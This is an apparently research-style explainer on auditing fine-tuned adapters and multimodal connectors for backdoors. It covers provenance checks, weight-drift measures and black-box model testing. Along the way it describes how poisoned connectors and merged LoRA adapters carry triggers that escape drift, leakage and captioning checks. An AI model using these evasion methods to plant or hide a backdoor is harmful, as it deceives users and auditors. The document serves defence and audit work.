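# Auditing a fine-tuned adapter or projector for hidden backdoors, with and without a trusted reference copy

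## What is being audited, and the backdoor that prompted the advice

Developers often build AI systems out of parts that other people trained. A team that wants a chatbot able to discuss photographs can take a language model from one organisation, an image encoder from another, and the small network that joins them from a third. It may then add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises the language model for some task. The adapter and the joining network take little computing power to train and are easy to share. They are also convenient places to hide a backdoor, a behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the part works as advertised, so ordinary quality tests don't reveal the backdoor.

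An auditor of such a part tries to determine, from its weights and behaviour, whether it carries a backdoor. How much they can do depends on whether they have a trusted reference, a copy they have good reason to believe is clean. In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a backdoor in connectors, the networks that join encoders to language models. The first version of their paper, from May 2026, also listed a few checks for defenders, only some of which need a reference.

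### How the parts fit together

A language model cuts text into tokens, looks up a vector for each token, and passes the sequence of vectors through its layers. Images and sound recordings have no entries in that lookup table, so an encoder, a network trained separately on images, audio or other inputs, turns them into feature vectors. These differ in length and arrangement from the vectors the language model has learned to interpret. The connector, or projector, converts them into vectors that the language model can process alongside the vectors for text tokens.

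The simplest connector is a single matrix. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper that introduced the LLaVA family of open models, defines it as

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \quad \text{with } Z_v = g(X_v)$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $g$ is the encoder, $Z_v$ is the set of features it outputs, and $W$ is the trainable matrix. The result, $H_v$, is a sequence of "visual tokens", each with the same dimension as the language model's word vectors. Everything the language model receives about the image has passed through $W$.

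*LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026) divides current connectors into two main designs. Projection connectors consist of a linear layer or a small two-layer network, and they output one vector for every image patch. Query-based resamplers use a set of learned query vectors to extract information from the encoder's features and compress it into a fixed number of outputs, which is 64 in Flamingo's resampler and 32 in BLIP-2's. In many systems, the developers freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the connector between them. The connector then determines what visual information reaches the language model, as *MS-Resampler* (2026) points out, and its influence is disproportionate to its size.

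*PandaGPT* (Su, Lan and colleagues, 2023), which describes one of the systems that Wang and colleagues attacked, shows that this influence can extend to kinds of input absent from the connector's training. The system joins a language model, Vicuna-13B, to ImageBind, an encoder that places six kinds of input (images and video, text, audio, depth, thermal images and motion-sensor readings) in one shared vector space. Both stayed frozen while the team trained a linear projection between them and some adapter weights on Vicuna, which together equal about 0.4% of Vicuna's parameter count. Training used 160,000 examples that paired images with conversations and took about seven hours on eight GPUs. The examples included no audio, yet the finished system could answer questions about a recording of a barking dog, because the connector receives sounds and images in the same vector space. Behaviour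 learned through training on one modality can therefore carry over to others, whether it is useful or planted.

Wang and colleagues place the large commercial models Gemini and GPT-4o among the systems that process all modalities in a single backbone, with no separate connector that an outsider could replace. The connector audit applies to open models that people assemble from separate parts.

### What a LoRA adapter is

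An adapter modifies a language model without touching the original weights. In the most common type, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, the developer freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns an addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where the rank $r$ is small. The largest example from Hu and colleagues is GPT-3, which has a width of 12,288. A square matrix of that size holds about 151 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ with a rank of 4 together hold 98,304. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change a model needs to learn a new task has low rank, and they found that a rank of one or two could be enough even for GPT-3.

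Training begins with $B$ at zero, so $BA$ also starts at zero and its final value comes entirely from fine-tuning. An adapter file therefore gives an auditor the weight change directly, up to a constant scaling factor. A connector file contains complete weights, so the auditor needs a second file to subtract to see what changed. The same is true of an adapter if the publisher merges it by computing $W_0 + BA$ and releases only the sum. Anyone with a copy of $W_0$ can then recover the change by subtraction.

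### Why the parts travel separately

People use adapters partly because they are small. In the GPT-3 example of Hu and colleagues, the file for one adapted model shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted models that share one base model take about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. An operator can keep the base model in memory and swap adapters in and out as requests arrive.

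Developers distribute connectors separately partly for reasons of software design. llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models on personal computers, typically requires two files for a multimodal model, the language model and a "multimodal projector" that handles image encoding and projection. Its developers keep the two apart because preprocessing and projection differ so much between vision models. Connectors are also shared for reuse. LLaVA's *Model Zoo* lists pretrained projector weights separately so that other people can start their own training from them. On Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, the user weizhiwang offers a connector in *llava-v1.5-llama-3-8b-pretrain-clip-large* as a single 42-megabyte file, or about 21 million numbers at two bytes each. The site labels the file "Safe" and lists the three code imports inside it. The label refers to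 harmful code that might run when the file loads, not to what the weights do.

The supply of such parts is large. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than two million public models on the site in 2025 and observed that users were increasingly producing fine-tuned models and adapters. Alibaba's Qwen models alone had more than 113,000 derivatives by March 2026. Constellation Research, quoting a later Hugging Face report, puts the number at 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 added a day over the first seven months of 2026. These totals include every kind of derivative, not only adapters. About half of all models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads, which suggests that few people other than the author have looked closely at a typical small component.

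### What a backdoor is, and why ordinary tests miss it

A backdoor has a trigger, such as a phrase in a prompt or a pattern in an image, and a target output, which is the response the attacker wants. The target output might be a false statement, insecure code, or compliance with a request that the model would otherwise refuse. The attacker wants a high attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target output. The attacker also wants no leakage, which is the appearance of the target output, or a raised probability of it, on inputs without the trigger.

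Ordinary evaluation can miss a backdoor. A buyer who tests a connector on several thousand photographs learns how well it captions them, but if none contains the trigger, a backdoored connector can score as well as a clean one. The buyer cannot try every possible trigger.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts releasing a malicious model for others to build on as model poisoning, a form of supply-chain attack. It cites research in which backdoors survived both the downstream user's fine-tuning and additional safety training. The agency says that conventional scanning of model files helps with some supply-chain risks, but that finding a poisoned model requires new methods. Until those exist, it advises developers to treat models as untrusted components and to design applications that limit the damage from attacker-controlled outputs.

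### What a trusted reference can settle

"Trusted reference" covers several different things, and they answer different questions.

If the publisher has announced a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, a defender can compute the hash of the downloaded file and compare the two. NIST recommends this check for downloaded training data, and it works the same way for weights. A match means that nobody altered the file on its way from the publisher, and file signing can add evidence of who the publisher is. The check cannot detect a backdoor that the publisher planted during training, because the published hash would be computed from the backdoored file.

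The parent is the version of the component, or of the model, from before the fine-tuning under audit. With the parent in hand the defender can compute the weight change,

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{audited}} - W_{\text{parent}},$$

and can also run both versions on the same inputs to see where they differ. This settles what the fine-tuning changed. Whether the change is malicious remains open, because honest fine-tuning changes weights and behaviour as well; that is its purpose. The comparison also rests on the parent being clean. If the parent already contained the backdoor, subtraction would cancel it. An adapter always has a parent, namely the base model it modifies. A connector that somebody trained from random starting weights has none in any useful sense.

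To judge whether a change is unusual, the defender needs examples of ordinary change. They can make some by fine-tuning the parent several times on trusted data, then compare the audited component with the range of sizes and patterns of change in these clean fine-tunes. This is practical for small parts, since PandaGPT's whole training run took a working day. The difficulty is choosing the data. If the publisher trained on medical scans and the defender on holiday photographs, the defender may flag an honest component merely because the data differed.

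### The poisoned connectors

In Wang and colleagues' attack, the attacker controls only the connector. The encoder and the language model are clean and stay frozen. The attacker takes a clean connector and fine-tunes it on ordinary examples mixed with a few poisoned ones, all variants of a single item from one modality. The connector learns to send the poisoned items to a small region of its output space, and the language model responds to vectors from that region with the target output. The training also penalises any departure from the clean connector, in its weights or in its outputs on clean examples.

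The trigger in this design is a poisoned region of the connector's output space. Older backdoors in image classifiers usually respond to a fixed pattern, such as a patch in the corner of a picture. Here the attacker works offline, without access to the deployed system, to compute a small perturbation that moves an ordinary image or recording's representation into the poisoned region. The attacker then submits the perturbed input with a matching prompt. A defender who inspects inputs for a recurring pattern will not find one. Because the modalities share a space, a perturbed recording can set off a backdoor planted with a picture.

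Wang and colleagues tested PandaGPT and NExT-GPT, which have projection connectors, and ChatBridge, which has a query-based one. The target output was the harmless sentence "This is a backdoor", and each setting used 3,000 perturbed inputs. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the complete sentence.

| System | Modality used for poisoning | Perturbed images | Perturbed audio | Perturbed text |
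|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaGPT | Image | 99.5 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| PandaGPT | Audio | 74.5 | 99.8 | 98.5 |
| PandaGPT | Text | 92.5 | 95.0 | 99.7 |
| NExT-GPT | Image | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| NExT-GPT | Audio | 96.0 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| NExT-GPT | Text | 99.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| ChatBridge | Image | 100.0 | 61.0 | not applicable |
| ChatBridge | Audio | 89.0 | 100.0 | not applicable |

ChatBridge has no text results because its text inputs bypass the connector.

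These figures are best cases for the attacker, each the highest that Wang and colleagues reached within their limits on the size of the perturbation. Under the tightest limits, perturbed audio never set off PandaGPT's image backdoor, and perturbed images set off its audio backdoor 1.5% of the time. The text column calls for more caution because those perturbations were continuous changes to the encoder's text embeddings, which need not correspond to any sentence a person could type. Wang and colleagues describe that setup as a diagnostic.

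As a baseline, they also attacked a clean PandaGPT connector by optimising inputs directly until the model produced the target sentence. This succeeded for 81.5% of images, 98.5% of audio clips and 99.2% of text inputs. The attack is more demanding than one that uses the poisoned connector, because it requires repeated feedback from the system under attack. But it shows that a clean connector can also produce an arbitrary sentence under enough optimisation, so an auditor who forces a suspicious output in this way has not yet shown that a backdoor exists.

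### What the attack left measurable

For PandaGPT, Wang and colleagues also measured how conspicuous the poisoned connectors were. They compared each connector's weights with those of its clean counterpart, using cosine similarity and relative Frobenius change. Cosine similarity treats each set of weights as one long vector and measures how closely their directions match, with 1 meaning the same direction. Relative Frobenius change is the size of the difference divided by the size of the original, $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F / \lVert W_{\text{clean}} \rVert_F$, where the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They then captioned unmodified inputs from the modality used for poisoning, scored the captions with standard measures of overlap with human-written ones, and counted how often the target sentence appeared. Brackets show the change from the clean connector's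 score.

| Backdoor | Cosine similarity | Relative Frobenius change | Leakage | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.998 | 0.064 | 0.0 | 0.0700 (0.00) | 0.2571 (0.00) | 0.2124 (0.00) |
| Audio | above 0.97 | 0.238 | 0.0 | 0.0086 (0.00) | 0.1717 (+0.02) | 0.1862 (0.00) |
| Text | above 0.97 | 0.214 | 0.0 | 0.0258 (+0.01) | 0.2430 (+0.07) | 0.2705 (+0.01) |

The target sentence never appeared, and the distance between ordinary inputs and the poisoned anchor helps explain why. Their average cosine similarity, measured separately after the connector, was between 0.19 and 0.54 depending on the modalities, and successful perturbation raised it to at least 0.95. The count of zero is still weak evidence about other inputs, or about small increases in the sentence's probability that don't change the output.

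No captioning score fell noticeably, so a buyer checking for damage would have been satisfied. The connector with the text backdoor scored 0.243 on ROUGE-L, which is 0.07, or roughly 40%, above the clean connector's score, presumably because the fine-tuning included ordinary captions. A defender who had the clean connector could have noticed the change, but a benign fine-tune would also improve captioning.

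The image backdoor was also hard to remove. After 20 epochs of further fine-tuning on clean data, it still responded to 81.0% of perturbed images and more than 99% of perturbed audio and text inputs.

### The advice to auditors

In section VII.C ("Potential Mitigations") of the May 2026 version, Wang and colleagues gave separate advice for defenders with and without a trusted reference copy. A defender with one can measure parameter drift, the size of the weight change, or use clean-set probing, which means running the reference and the audited connector on the same trigger-free inputs and comparing their representations or outputs. For a defender without one, they suggested testing the component on clean inputs that its publisher has not seen, checking whether the system treats the same content alike when it arrives as image, audio or text, and probing for leaked target outputs.

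Wang and colleagues did not test any of this as an audit. They did not set a threshold and count how many clean and how many poisoned connectors it flagged in a mixed set. The revised version of November 2026 omits the passage, and its closing lines mention representation-level auditing only in general terms.

The advice also fits poorly with the paper's own measurements. Two of the recommended checks are for drift and leakage, but Wang and colleagues had presented their results on both as evidence that the backdoor was stealthy. An auditor who applied these checks to the image-poisoned connector would have found a cosine similarity of 0.998 and no leaked sentence in any caption. Whether a relative change of 0.064, or even 0.238, is small enough to hide a backdoor depends on how far honest fine-tuning moves the same weights, and the paper's comparison included no honest fine-tunes. The captioning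 scores were the closest the paper came to clean-set probing. It reported no cross-modal consistency check on ordinary inputs, although a backdoor that any modality can trigger seems an obvious candidate for one.

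## Checking where the component came from

A defender who has the exact file that should be running can compare its hash with that of the deployed file. This shows whether the two files differ, and the defender doesn't have to choose a threshold or know how far honest fine-tuning moves the weights. An attacker who knows about the check cannot train a component to pass it, because a good hash function makes it infeasible to construct a different file with the same hash.

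*BadEngram* (2026) studies backdoors in the memory tables that some language models consult. It tests this kind of check by comparing a complete Qwen model with a manifest, a list of expected hashes signed by the publisher. The check accepted the clean model and rejected it after the attack had altered a few of its weights, even though the altered model behaved normally on most inputs.

### From a hash to a signature

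A hash is only as trustworthy as the place it came from. An attacker who can replace a file on a download page can often replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature solves this by tying the hash to the publisher's identity. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for model signatures from the Open Source Security Foundation. It works as follows:

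1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the component, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer.
2. The publisher lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the whole list with a private key.
3. The user checks the signature with the matching public key and confirms that it belongs to a publisher they trust.
4. The user recomputes the hashes of the files on disk and compares each one with the manifest.

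Anyone who steals a publisher's private key can sign malicious files in the publisher's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate, and uses it to sign the files. A public log records the signature. Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default for models, partly because it prevents "split-view" attacks, in which one user receives a different model from everyone else.

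A valid signature proves that the files haven't changed since the holder of the signing identity signed them. This rules out tampering by the site that hosts them. NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. The guide advises publishers to sign as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the weights before release. It advises users to verify the files again just before loading them into memory.

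### Replaying the training

Publishers can also sign statements about how they made a component, such as which data they used, but a signature doesn't prove that a statement is true. A user who catches a false statement can stop trusting the signer, but may already have run the component. Reproducible training records let someone else check the statements by repeating part of the training.

In the *SciCheck* (2026) procedure, the trainer divides the training run into segments of a fixed number of steps. For each segment, the trainer saves the weights and optimizer state at the start, the list of training batches, and the weights at the end. The trainer then combines the hashes of these records in a Merkle tree and publishes the tree's single root hash, which commits the trainer to all the records. After the trainer publishes the root, a random draw determines which segments the verifier will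 check. For each of these, the verifier restores the starting state, repeats the steps on the declared data, and measures how far the resulting weights are from the recorded end weights, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

The chance of catching a dishonest trainer depends on how many segments the verifier replays and how many the trainer falsified. If the verifier replays ten of a run's 100 segments, a trainer who falsified one segment escapes nine times in ten, while one who falsified twenty escapes about one time in ten. Adapter training takes little enough compute to allow fairly thorough replay. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a trial on a rank-8 adapter for a seven-billion-parameter model. The verifier selected ten steps after the trainer had sealed the records, accepted seven and stopped at the eighth, having replayed 34 steps in total. The replay needed about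 72 gibibytes of GPU memory, which a single data-centre card can provide.

Rounding makes replay less exact than hashing. Computers round after each addition, and different hardware adds numbers in different orders, so honest repetitions of a training step can differ slightly. *SciCheck* has to tolerate these differences, which again requires a threshold. *OPEN-1B* (2026) removes the threshold by fixing the order of operations, so that anyone can replay any step of the published run on one ordinary machine and get identical bits. *OVIG* (2026) cautions that exact replay is hard to introduce where developers have optimised training for speed. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combine occasional replay with quick behavioural fingerprints. Their method also lets a verifier check whether the training data included a particular item, and they tested it on language models of up to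 two billion parameters.

A matching full replay shows that the declared data and recipe produced these weights. A publisher who puts poisoned examples in the declared dataset will still pass, but the auditor can search that dataset, and poisoned examples are usually easier to recognise than poisoned weights. Replay requires the publisher to keep records from the start, so it cannot help with an adapter already uploaded without them.

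### What provenance leaves open

A signature, like a published hash, doesn't protect against a publisher who planted the backdoor. CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and tells publishers to test for those separately. Signatures are most useful for components from organisations with a reputation to protect, but many adapters come from individuals the user has never heard of.

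At the OWASP application security conference in November 2026, Das (2026) presented a backdoor in Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a Cisco security model that ships in Cisco and Splunk products. The backdoor consists of 136 kilobytes of new weights inserted between two layers, less than a thousandth of one percent of the model's size at two bytes per parameter. It responds only to a hidden phrase, and Das reports that it passes a byte-for-byte hash comparison and every provenance check now in use.

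A hash comparison can miss an added layer like this if the layer arrives in a separate file and the original weight files are unchanged, or if the publisher computed the expected hash after inserting the layer. In the first case, a defender needs to check every file on the manifest and reject any unlisted file. Das recommends recording a hash of the model's structure on receipt, attaching that record to the signature, scanning the weights, and checking for changes from the baseline each time the model loads. Das also stress-tested this workflow, found where it fails, and advises using it alongside signing and behavioural monitoring.

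A backdoor built into a model's structure can survive even when all the model's weights are replaced. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers reset all the weights of an image classifier and retrained it on clean data. The structural backdoor still had an attack success rate of 96.2%, while the rate for a conventional backdoor stored in the weights fell below 2%. Subtracting one copy's weights from the other's covers only the matrices that both copies contain, so an auditor should first confirm that the copies have the same layers and connections and run the same code.

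Checking an adapter's origin is also difficult because people keep modifying adapters after the original publisher has signed them. Users add the weights of different adapters together and share the result. *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can merge one backdoored adapter into many other people's task adapters without further training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the merged adapters averaged 84.7% on eight commonsense-reasoning tests, compared with 87.5% for the task adapters alone, and the backdoors worked 95.8% of the time. Scores fell further on a coding test, from 43.7% to 34.0%. A platform could flag the simplest version of the attack because it modifies an unusual combination of matrices, but Liu and colleagues found that an attacker can disguise this.

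The signature on the original adapter doesn't cover the merged file, and whoever merged it can validly sign the merged version. CoSAI proposes a chain of signatures linking each derived file to its source files. Because this kind of merging is simple arithmetic, a defender who has all the declared ingredients can repeat it and compare the result with the merged file. An undeclared ingredient would make the two differ.

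Hashes also give false alarms. Quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory, changes nearly every byte of a clean copy. Merging an adapter into its base model rewrites the matrices that the adapter modifies. In either case the hash no longer matches, as with a backdoored copy, and the mismatch doesn't show how large or important the difference is. CoSAI asks publishers to sign each of these versions separately. If they haven't, a defender can quantise the trusted original with the same software and settings and compare hashes, provided the software produces the same output each time.

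### Checking the copy that is running

All of these checks require access to files. A customer of a remote service sees only its responses, and the operator may be running something other than the copy the customer audited. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test for this. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy, collects several responses from each, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

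Their test counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. If $k(y,y')$ is that count, $P$ is the trusted copy's distribution of responses to a prompt and $Q$ is the service's, then the distance between them is

$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P,\, y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

averaged over the prompts. The distance is large when responses resemble others from the same source more than they resemble those from the other source. To find out how large it could be by chance, the auditor can shuffle the responses between the two groups many times and recalculate it.

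With 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each, the test detected quantised and watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%, at a false positive rate of 5%. When Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Llama models in 2024, it flagged 11. The test could also detect fine-tuning from prompts unrelated to the training data. After Llama-3 8B had been trained on computer code for 42 steps, the test detected the change more than half the time using passages from Wikipedia. A fine-tune that plants a backdoor might leave similar traces on ordinary prompts, although this experiment updated all the weights rather than training an adapter.

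Cai, Shi and colleagues got weaker results from the same test in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). On smaller models, the test's power to detect quantisation stayed below 20%. They also noted that a dishonest provider can send only some requests to the substitute, or recognise the auditor's prompts and answer those with the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a successor that needs only one response per prompt from the service. The auditor ranks that response against many from a local copy, and the ranks should be evenly spread if the models are the same.

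Some services also return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible token and carry much more information than the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x", requested one token in return, and compared the average log probabilities over repeated requests. This was enough to detect one step of full fine-tuning. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes across 189 services, but the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software.

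LoRA fine-tuning was the hardest change to detect for every method tested. After 16 steps, an adapter had changed the weights of a small Qwen model about one thousandth as much as full fine-tuning had. Both runs used the same very low learning rate, but developers usually train adapters at higher rates, so real adapters should be easier to detect.

A more exact approach is to replay the service's responses on a trusted copy. Simply repeating the request fails because rounding differences can change the response. In one experiment, 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model produced 80 different responses even with random sampling turned off. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the provider and verifier share the random seed used to choose tokens, and the verifier checks the tokens one at a time. More than 98% of tokens matched when the provider was honest, and about 300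 tokens were enough to detect four-bit quantisation almost perfectly.

Hidden instructions are a common source of false alarms because a provider may add text before the user's message, which changes the responses but not the weights. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites results from *AgentProv* (2026) in which such text caused Gao and colleagues' test to reject honest models 67% of the time and the rank-based test to reject them 53% of the time. *AgentProv* avoids much of the problem by comparing which tools a model selects. It accepted seven of nine commercial services, while the older tests accepted one and two.

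Parikh instead identifies a model from one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound". Of 96 services, 92 answered most like the model they claimed to offer. One that advertised Llama 4 Maverick was running Gemma 4. The method is good at detecting when one model has been swapped for another, but a model with a backdoored adapter would probably still resemble its own base model more than any other.

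*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, cautions that passing Gao and colleagues' test doesn't guarantee that a service runs the model it advertises, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. The test can also miss a backdoor, since those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger. Cai and colleagues suggest trusted execution environments, hardware that isolates a computation and can attest to which model is running. This hardware would extend the hash check to a remote service, but only if the provider adopts it.

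### Why not deploy the trusted copy?

A defender who has the exact expected file can simply deploy it. In most audits, however, the trusted reference is the parent, which lacks whatever the fine-tuning added. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 70.4% on the commonsense tests by itself and 87.5% with a task adapter, and that gain is the reason to download the adapter. Comparing hashes with the parent would only confirm that the weights differ, which the user already knew.

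The defender could also deploy a clean fine-tune of their own, which may be the safest choice for a small component. But people often download a component because its publisher had data they don't have. In that case, they have to judge the downloaded component by how it differs from its parent.

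## How far the weights have moved

The size of that difference is the easiest thing to measure. An auditor can summarise the component's weight change, $\Delta W$ (its parameter drift), in a few numbers. For a connector with 21 million weights, this takes a laptop about a second.

An auditor can compare the weights without test inputs or a guess at the trigger. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, researchers developed weight analysis partly because privacy concerns, limited resources or a lack of input data can rule out behavioural tests. Khilar (2026) points out in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that the auditor also avoids running a program that may misbehave on an input nobody has guessed. The comparison covers the whole component, so if the rest of the system is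 clean, any backdoor that the fine-tuning added must lie somewhere in $\Delta W$.

### The measures

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Relative Frobenius change | $\varepsilon = \lVert \Delta W \rVert_F \,/\, \lVert W_{\text{ref}} \rVert_F$ |
| Cosine of the flattened weights | $\langle W_{\text{ref}}, W_{\text{aud}} \rangle \,/\, (\lVert W_{\text{ref}} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{\text{aud}} \rVert_F)$ |
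| Mean row-wise cosine | $\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos(w_i^{\text{ref}}, w_i^{\text{aud}})$ |
| Change in layer $l$ | $\varepsilon_l = \lVert \Delta W_l \rVert_F \,/\, \lVert W_{\text{ref},l} \rVert_F$ |
| Largest singular value of the change | $\sigma_1(\Delta W) = \max_{\lVert x \rVert = 1} \lVert \Delta W x \rVert$ |

The angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries, and $w_i$ is the $i$-th of a matrix's $m$ rows. The revised version of *Cross-Modal Backdoors in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2026) reports the mean row-wise cosine alongside the two measures described earlier.

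Each row of a connector's final matrix produces one coordinate of its output, so the row-wise cosine checks the coordinates separately. The lowest row cosine is more useful than the mean, which can hide a large change in a single row. In a matrix with 4,096 rows, one row could turn at right angles to its old direction and lower the mean by only 0.0002.

A single figure for the whole component can hide a heavily altered layer in the same way. The total is a weighted average of the layers:

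$$\varepsilon^2 = \sum_l \frac{\lVert W_{\text{ref},l} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_{\text{ref}} \rVert_F^2}\, \varepsilon_l^2$$

Suppose one layer accounts for 1% of the squared norm and changes by 64% of its own norm, while the other layers stay the same. The relative change across all layers is then 0.064, the figure Wang and colleagues reported for their image backdoor.

The largest singular value of $\Delta W$, $\sigma_1$, is the most that the matrix's output can move for an input of length 1. *ProjLens* (2026) measured $\sigma_1$ for four backdoors in the two-layer projector of LLaVA-1.5. In the second layer's matrix, it was about 2.1 for a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests and below 1.7 for the others. The paper describes these values as surprisingly low. But unlike $\varepsilon$, $\sigma_1$ depends on the scale of the weights, so judging whether 2.1 is high or low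 requires a comparison with clean fine-tunes of the same projector.

### What the published figures mean

Relative Frobenius change and cosine similarity are closely related. Let $c$ be the cosine between $\Delta W$ and $W_{\text{ref}}$, which shows how much of the change points along the original weights. Expanding the squared length of $W_{\text{ref}} + \Delta W$ gives

$$\cos(W_{\text{ref}}, W_{\text{aud}}) = \frac{1 + \varepsilon c}{\sqrt{1 + 2\varepsilon c + \varepsilon^2}}$$

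With millions of weights, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. If the change were unrelated to the original 21 million weights, $c$ would typically be about 0.0002 in magnitude. Setting $c$ to zero gives a cosine of $1/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$ between the original and fine-tuned weights. For any $c$, this cosine is at least $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$ when $\varepsilon < 1$.

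| Backdoor | Relative Frobenius change | Cosine if $c = 0$ | Lowest possible cosine | Cosine reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.064 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Audio | 0.238 | 0.973 | 0.971 | above 0.97 |
| Text | 0.214 | 0.978 | 0.977 | above 0.97 |

The reported cosines and Frobenius changes therefore give the same information. For example, the audio-poisoned connector's Frobenius change of 0.238 already implies a cosine above 0.97. If the change is spread fairly evenly over the rows, the row-wise cosine adds nothing new either.

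Cosine similarity also makes drift look smaller than it is. A small change of relative size $\varepsilon$ lowers the cosine by about $\varepsilon^2/2$, so a change equal to 24% of the original norm lowers it by less than 3%. Rescaling doesn't affect the cosine at all. Doubling every weight leaves it at exactly 1, even though the change is as large as the original weights (a relative Frobenius change of 1).

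Wang and colleagues call the drift of the audio and text backdoors "moderate". Published figures for honest training of other models vary too widely to give a clear standard. When Khilar fine-tuned small language models on clean data, the weights moved by only 0.06% to 0.11% of their original norm. The image-poisoned connector had the smallest drift of the three, at 6.4%, which is still roughly 60 to 110 times as far. But 6.4% looks normal next to the original LoRA experiments on GPT-3, where an ordinary rank-4 adapter changed one attention matrix by 11% of its norm and a rank-64 adapter changed it by 6%.

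To interpret Wang and colleagues' figures, a defender would still need to know how far an honest fine-tune moves the PandaGPT connector's weights. The researchers fine-tuned the image-poisoned connector on clean data to try to remove the backdoor, but didn't publish how far this moved the weights. They trained the poisoned connectors on 50 poisoned and 450 clean examples, so a defender could measure a baseline with little compute by repeating the same run with 500 clean examples.

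### Why a small drift can have a large effect

The Frobenius norm adds up the change over all directions. If $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n$ are the singular values of $\Delta W$, the factors by which it stretches inputs along $n$ perpendicular directions, then

$$\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2$$

If a change to a matrix with 1,024 singular directions is spread evenly across them, each singular value of the change equals $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F / \sqrt{1024}$, or 1/32 of the norm. If the whole change is in one direction, that direction's singular value equals the full norm. So the same measured drift can move one direction 32 times as far as it would if the change were spread evenly.

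If the original matrix stretches every direction by the same factor $s$, its norm is $32s$, and the image backdoor's figure of 0.064 means that the norm of the change is about $2.05s$. If the change is spread evenly, it moves the output for any input by 6.4% of its length. If it is concentrated in one direction, it moves the output for inputs along that direction by 205% and has no effect on inputs perpendicular to it. An auditor who tested the connector on photographs whose features had little of that direction in them would see almost no difference. Real matrices stretch some directions much more than others, so the percentage would be lower for directions the original matrix stretches strongly and higher for those it barely stretches.

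The benign rank-4 GPT-3 adapter changed the matrix by only 11% overall, but its contribution along the directions it altered was more than 20 times as large as the original matrix's. A change of rank $r$ has at most $r$ nonzero singular values, so the largest must be at least $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F / \sqrt{r}$, which is half the norm of the change for rank 4. Because LoRA concentrates change by design, an auditor can't treat concentration by itself as a sign of a backdoor.

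A small $\sigma_1$ does not guarantee safety either. It limits how far the altered matrix's output can move, but even a small movement can change the language model's most likely next token.

### Differences that have no effect

Drift can also be large when nothing important has changed. This happens most easily when an auditor compares the two matrices in a LoRA file separately. *W2T* (2026), which presents a method for predicting what an adapter does from its weights, explains that for any invertible matrix $G$,

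$$(BG)(G^{-1}A) = BA$$

The same adapter can therefore be stored as many different pairs of files. If $G$ is minus the identity matrix, every number in both files changes sign. The cosine between the old and new files is $-1$, the lowest possible value, but the adapter behaves exactly as before.

The auditor should compare the products instead, and include the scaling factor. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) writes the adapted matrix as $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where $\alpha$ is a setting that usually sits in a separate configuration file. With a rank of 64 and an $\alpha$ of 128, the real weight change is twice $BA$. Someone who edits only the configuration can double it again. Computing the norm doesn't require multiplying out the full matrix, because

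$$\lVert BA \rVert_F^2 = \operatorname{tr}\!\left[(B^\top B)(A A^\top)\right]$$

and both matrices in brackets have only $r$ rows and $r$ columns.

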